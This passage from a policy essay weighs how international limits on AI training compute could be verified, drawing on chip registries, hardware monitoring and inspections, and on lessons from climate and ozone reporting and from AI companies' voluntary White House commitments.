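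So the staff is affordable, but the formula covers only chips in the directory. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. About 3.4 million chips outside China belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s, fewer than one in ten thousand of those 3.4 million, could complete the run in the example if they ran at full speed for a year.

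Shavit acknowledges this and other gaps. Many of the chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find or refit them. Shavit also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need large training runs on specialised chips, and the design does not address small models or copies of a finished one. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which chips should be logging. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only those that the Prover opens to monitoring.

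The hardest open problem is proving that a training transcript, the record of how a model was trained, is genuine. Other researchers had already defeated early methods of doing this, and Shavit needs one that holds up against a state willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training run. Shavit presents the paper as a list of problems whose solution would make such a treaty verifiable.

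### What exists and what does not

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, try to avoid depending on any one of these solutions. They propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

1. Security features inside the AI chips, as in Shavit's design.
2. Network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared.
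3. Sensors such as power meters, which show whether the declared work adds up to what the data centre actually did.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence work by governments.

The last three need little new technology and could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the first three until research progresses substantially.

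Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, the kind of agreement Shavit has in mind, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could after five years' work. Verification of agreements on AI-enabled weapons is very limited now and would still be limited after five years.

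They also doubt that new features inside chips are the quickest route to verification. Nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so one state would have to trust another's factories. Separate devices in the network could be simpler and use older manufacturing methods that both sides can inspect, and they might take only months to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such approach to collecting evidence of how a cluster is used, but it does not address undeclared computing power.

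Scher and Thiergart organise the subject around three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not taking part in a large training run, and making sure that a model under test is the one its developer really uses. They estimated in November 2024 how long various mechanisms would take to prepare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The two broadly agree where they overlap:

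| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Sealed or tamper-evident hardware around the chip | 1–5 years | Needs research |

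Ansari also lists proof of training, chips that count their own operations and remote off-switches among the mechanisms that need research. A treaty between rivals would need these most. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Ansari expects the most critical mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and install. Requiring such features is possible only because a few companies control advanced chipmaking, and that control could weaken by some time between 2032 and 2036.

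The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in its *Summary*, a 2026 plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, that inspections on the START model could begin almost at once. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to make up for immature technology with physical access, which is what governments are least willing to give.

Finding undeclared data centres may stay difficult even when the rest of the technology is ready. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that these concentrate on chips already under monitoring. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a centre of that size could complete a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP in a year. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think searching for secret sites may work only for those with over 50,000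 chips, and would rather track every chip from the factory onwards. As algorithms improve, dangerous models need less computation, so the search has to cover smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of undeclared data centres to be the first part of any treaty to fail.

The nuclear comparison is also weakest here. Inspectors can detect radioactive material at a border, but a smuggled AI chip looks like any other computer part, and a stolen model is only data. Ansari points out that the nuclear system also took decades to build.

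### Cost, secrecy and intrusion

Inspectors' wages would be a small part of the cost. Shavit lists three running costs for the Prover: interrupting training to save snapshots, storing transcripts in which each snapshot of the weights may fill terabytes, and repeating parts of the training. All three probably grow in proportion to the amount of computing. Shavit does not estimate the total but thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent far more readily than 20 per cent. He suggests starting with rough checks that use few resources and moving to more demanding ones only when something looks wrong.

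Secrecy is a more serious objection. The weights and code of a leading model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and in wartime they might be among a government's. Arms inspectors have faced this problem too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the missile crews. No comparable external measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous.

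The usual reply is a "neutral" data centre, a cluster of computers that both sides have inspected and cut off from the outside world. The Prover first hands over only hashes of its transcripts and later brings the real data to the cluster. The cluster checks that the data match the hashes, repeats parts of the training, tests the model against the rules and reports only whether it passed. In principle, the Verifier never sees the model. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds further protections, such as repeating the work on several different machines and wiping their memory afterwards. But the two sides would have to build a computer that neither could secretly tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart call for and also describe as a tall order. As an alternative, they suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips so that the chips can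 still run models but can hardly train a large one together. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, although it might also obstruct permitted work with images and video.

Critics also object that such a system would give someone great power over other people's computers. Shavit replies that it does not cover personal devices and, like nuclear inspections, works only as long as the Prover consents. The reply is less convincing for remote off-switches, which could let the few countries that make advanced chips shut down everyone else's. Ansari reports proposals to require several governments to approve any use of such a switch, but nobody has designed the arrangement in detail. For hardware that only monitors, Ansari recommends the IAEA's standard. A state can break into almost any single chip, but it cannot easily break into thousands without leaving traces that an inspector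 would find.

Even with good equipment, verification requires someone willing to accuse a state of cheating. AMC Insights (2026), a series from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, notes that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backed the suspect. It recommends that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that demanding certainty can prevent an agreement. Daley considers a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat compare the records with lists of chips. More access would give each side more assurance, but it would also reveal more of what the other wants to protect. Better analysis of the same data would catch more breaches but also extract more secrets. Opponents at home could use any remaining doubt to demand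 more inspections. Shavit similarly argues that the strictest possible checks may make states less likely to comply. Daley also accepts that no monitoring would help if one side expected a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, because that side would have no interest in a deal.

Daley's main example is the negotiation over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of technical calculations. The two sides failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

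## Where the two sides disagree, and what the climate record shows

The two sides disagree about how well compute figures track danger, how much concealment an agreement could survive, and whether publicity changes behaviour when no penalty follows. Governments have been filing climate reports for three decades, and that record can partly settle these disagreements.

### A tonne and a FLOP

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a steelworks in Hebei or a car in Ohio. The gas mixes through the atmosphere within about a year, and much of it stays there for centuries. The IPCC's 2021 assessment puts the warming at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so anyone can add up the national inventories and estimate the resulting warming.

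Other gases are harder to convert to the common unit. Counting a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide means measuring its warming over a century. Over 20 years the figure is about 84, because methane traps a lot of heat but soon breaks down. Negotiators had to decide which period mattered, but scientists could tell them what each choice implied.

Nobody has an equivalent of the 0.45 °C figure for computation. The danger of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP depends on its training data, its developer's methods and the tools people later connect to it. The methods also keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. EU negotiators agreed on their threshold of 10^25 in December 2023. If the trend has continued, matching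 a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would take about 4.4×10^23 now, roughly 23 times less. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which would make the reduction anything from sixfold to nearly 150-fold.

DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, is a concrete case. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

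6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. Yet in mathematics and programming tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models on sale. That September, DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that turning the base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for the base model. The jump in reasoning therefore took about 5 per cent more chip time, not counting earlier experiments.

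The computing a model uses when it runs also adds to its ability, and measures of training compute do not include it. In December 2024 the ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent at a standard setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) offers more support for counting FLOP. It attributes most of the measured efficiency gain since 2012 to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models improved much more slowly than the earlier estimates implied. Someone cheating with a small cluster may therefore gain less from new algorithms than an eight-month halving suggests, although R1 shows that a relatively small cluster can still produce a model near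 the frontier.

The usual reply is that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler argue this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and say regulators should base any restrictions on tests of the model. EU law works roughly this way. Developers can contest the presumption that applies at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

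This is a good answer for a reporting system backed by a regulator, but a much weaker one for an agreement that limits compute itself, such as Christoph's tradable permits or a ban on the largest runs. The compute limit is the rule in such an agreement, so the parties would have to keep lowering it as methods improved and negotiate each reduction. Climate negotiators have not had to make this kind of adjustment, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has always counted the same toward the total.

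Test results could show how well compute works as a filter. Evaluators would give the same dangerous-capability tests to models on both sides of a compute threshold and measure what share of the models below it score as high as a typical model above it. If the share is small, compute is a good enough filter. If it is large, or grows quickly from year to year, reports should start from capabilities.

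### How much error is tolerable

In 2015 China's statistics bureau raised its coal figures after an economic census found gaps in its data, especially from small companies and factories. For some years the increase was as much as 17 per cent. Foreign and Chinese researchers had already noticed problems in the data. Guan and colleagues showed in 2012 that emissions for 2010 were 1.4 billion tonnes higher when calculated from provincial energy statistics than from national ones.

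Another error went in the other direction, overstating emissions. Liu and colleagues analysed samples of Chinese coal and reported in 2015 that it released about 40 per cent less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default factor assumed. Their estimate of China's emissions for 2013 was 14 per cent below earlier international ones, even though they assumed the country burned more fuel than it had reported.

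These corrections depended on Chinese records and Chinese coal. Philippe (2016) argues in *Bringing Information Credibility Back Into Transparency* that this dependence is the problem, because a review panel with no measurements of its own can conclude little more than that a country's figures agree with one another. Philippe, who works on science and global security, wanted a worldwide monitoring network open to every government, modeled on the one used to detect nuclear tests.

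Outside measurement is most advanced for methane. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined ground and aircraft measurements and found that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60 per cent more methane than the official inventory showed. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the world's energy sector emitted about 70 per cent more methane than governments had reported. Standard emission factors describe equipment in normal working order, but a few broken valves and unlit flares can account for much of the gas. Satellites can now detect the largest leaks.

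Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to track. Satellites have measured the plumes of single large power stations, but a country's fossil-fuel total is difficult to work out from atmospheric measurements because forests, soils and oceans take up and release far more of the gas than industry emits. Climate TRACE, a non-profit coalition, instead estimates emissions from visible activity, such as steam rising from a power station, and publishes new figures each month.

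The best example of air samples revealing concealed activity comes from the ozone treaties. Since 2010, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues showed that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Outsiders can therefore detect a hidden industry without inspectors on the ground, but in this case it took about six years.

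A government that discovers another country's hidden emissions six years late has lost very little by the delay. If a country hid a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for that long, the extra warming would be about 0.003 °C, and the harm grows in proportion to the amount hidden.

An AI agreement would have much less room. Suppose that a chip inventory is 95 per cent complete, which would be respectable for a climate report, and take Shavit's example of a world with 10^7 chips that each perform 3×10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the missing 5 per cent could perform, in one day:

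5×10^5 chips × 3×10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 1.3×10^26 FLOP

That exceeds the threshold in California's law. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, the job would take two days. A cheat willing to wait 90 days would need far fewer chips. At the same utilisation, about 10,700 chips, roughly one in a thousand of the world's stock, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule this out, the inventory could miss only about 0.1 per cent of chips, a share nearly fifty times smaller than 5 per cent.

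The calculation makes inventories look somewhat worse than they are. Chips missing from a list mostly belong to many unrelated small owners, and someone would have to gather them in a few places and connect them before they could train a large model. Careless record-keeping alone does not produce a secret cluster, but a reviewer who sees only the totals cannot distinguish it from deliberate concealment.

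Supporters of reporting can also point out that AI chips are easier to track than coal. Coal comes from thousands of mines, but a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an auditor could compare the factories' shipments with the chips that owners declare. Large data centres are also hard to hide. At a kilowatt per chip, the 10,700 chips would draw about 11 megawatts, just above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres.

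Both arguments have force, but a cheat could split the cluster between two buildings, and control of the factories has not stopped smuggling. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low end is close to the number in the example, though many of the smuggled chips would have been slower than those in the example. Nobody was keeping a register that would have allowed a narrower estimate, which is an argument for creating one.

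The other difficulty is that climate reporting is slow. Under the Paris rules, the newest figures in an inventory may be two years old, so a report filed in December 2026 need not go beyond 2024. *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) says that with nearly 200 parties reporting every two years, a shortage of qualified reviewers has created bottlenecks. Eight consecutive 90-day training runs could fit between two such reports. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it would fall to an eighth over the same two years.

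An AI agreement need not copy this timetable, and the EU and California already set deadlines in days or weeks. Shorter deadlines prevent late reports from honest developers, but they don't help with a training run that its owner never declares.

Governments would learn more from a trial than from further argument. A willing country could let one team hide a known number of chips while another searched for them using factory shipment records, electricity data and satellite images. The share of chips found, and the weeks the search took, would measure the error that an agreement must tolerate. Until such a trial takes place, the sceptics have the stronger argument about any agreement that a single secret training run could defeat.

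### Publicity without penalties

The Paris Agreement relies on the hope that governments will behave better if others can see what they do. Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2019) doubted this in *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact*, written before governments began filing the new reports. They argued that openness can raise ambition only if the information is comparable, complete and timely, and that earlier reporting systems gave little reason to expect it would be.

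The best experimental evidence comes from Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. They asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its emissions by 25 per cent. Some participants read that the government then passed no new laws, others that its laws cut emissions by 5 per cent or by the full 25. Half of them also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. All then said whether they approved of what the government had done:

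| Government's action | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5 per cent cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25 per cent cut | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism lowered approval only for a government that had done part of what it promised. Without criticism, moving from partial to full compliance would raise a government's approval by 9 points. If foreigners criticised only broken promises, the gain would be about 30 points. In a follow-up experiment, apologising and promising to do more reduced the damage from 22 points to 8, while telling foreigners to mind their own business helped little. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries.

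These are large effects for a few sentences of text, but the participants could not avoid reading the criticism, whereas few Americans are likely to hear what a delegate asked at a UN session in Bonn. The experiments also measured opinion about an imaginary government, and opinion is only one influence on a real government.

Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act on Climate*, 77 per cent favoured using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on climate policy in their own country. Those who expected the largest effect tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, public concern about the climate and ambitious targets. Respondents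 expected the least effect in countries without strong democratic institutions, including China. The survey suggests that naming and shaming works best on governments already inclined to act, though it reflects the opinions of experts whose careers are tied to the process.

Scrutiny can also lower what governments promise. For *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, Fransen and Meckling (2026) interviewed 40 ministers, negotiators and other experts involved in designing NDCs. Some motives, such as attracting climate finance or setting an example, led governments to aim higher. Fear of losing credibility led them to aim lower, because a country that misses an ambitious target looks worse than one that meets an easy one. Less democratic countries and the largest emitters worried most about this. One interviewee explained that leaders of a one-party state expect to still be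 in office when the target is due, so they have to be sure they can meet it.

This complicates the survey's conclusion about China. A government like China's may care a good deal about scrutiny and respond by promising only what it already expects to do. If an AI agreement let parties set their own commitments, some of the most important parties would probably also make reliable but modest promises.

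Under Kyoto, reviews could lead to penalties. In April 2008 the enforcement branch found that Greece lacked a proper system for compiling its emissions inventory and suspended it from the carbon markets. Greece reorganised the work and regained access that November. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania later went through much the same process. A mild penalty evidently can get a country to fix its emissions accounting, at least when the country wants to keep taking part and the problem is easy to fix.

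Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but its own public inventories showed that by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above that level. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would leave the Protocol, and the environment minister said that staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the end of the period in which Canada had to meet its target, so the enforcement branch never ruled on the overshoot. The measurement had worked, but Canada left because compliance had become expensive and withdrawal carried no penalty.

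The United States has since abandoned a system that has no penalties. By February 2025 every developed country, including the United States, had filed its first Paris report. The 90 reports still missing were all due from other parties (Pingault and Martius, 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). Two months later the Trump administration missed the deadline for the annual inventory that the country was still required to submit under the climate convention. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the finished document through a freedom-of-information request and published it.

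The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In November it skipped the annual climate conference for the second year in a row, Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks. Other Nations Are Trying to Fill the Void*.

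Outsiders can still track American emissions. A UN report in October found that they rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. That was 70 per cent of the combined increase in the 124 countries whose emissions went up (Borenstein, 2026, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate change*). The report named the United States as a main reason the outlook had worsened, but the administration did not change course. The first row of Tingley and Tomz's table would lead one to expect this, since foreign criticism can do little when a government does not even claim to be complying.

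AI companies have also made promises with no penalties for breaking them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

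A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke its word, and companies can have good reasons to keep security details private. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. The low scores therefore reflect as much on the White House, which set up no way of checking, as on the companies. A Paris-style report in a common format would have fixed the reporting problem, but it would not have shown whether the model weights were well protected.

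In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new White House commitments, which include independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the arrangement as continued self-regulation. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) concludes that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

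The pact does allow a useful comparison. Since August, the EU has been able to fine several of the same companies for breaching the AI Act, while in Washington they have only made promises. If researchers repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise in a year or two, they can check whether the companies do more where a regulator can fine them than where they have only promised to act. The second round of Paris reports, due this month, will offer a similar test of whether countries that faced hard questions in the first round have changed their policies more than those that faced none.
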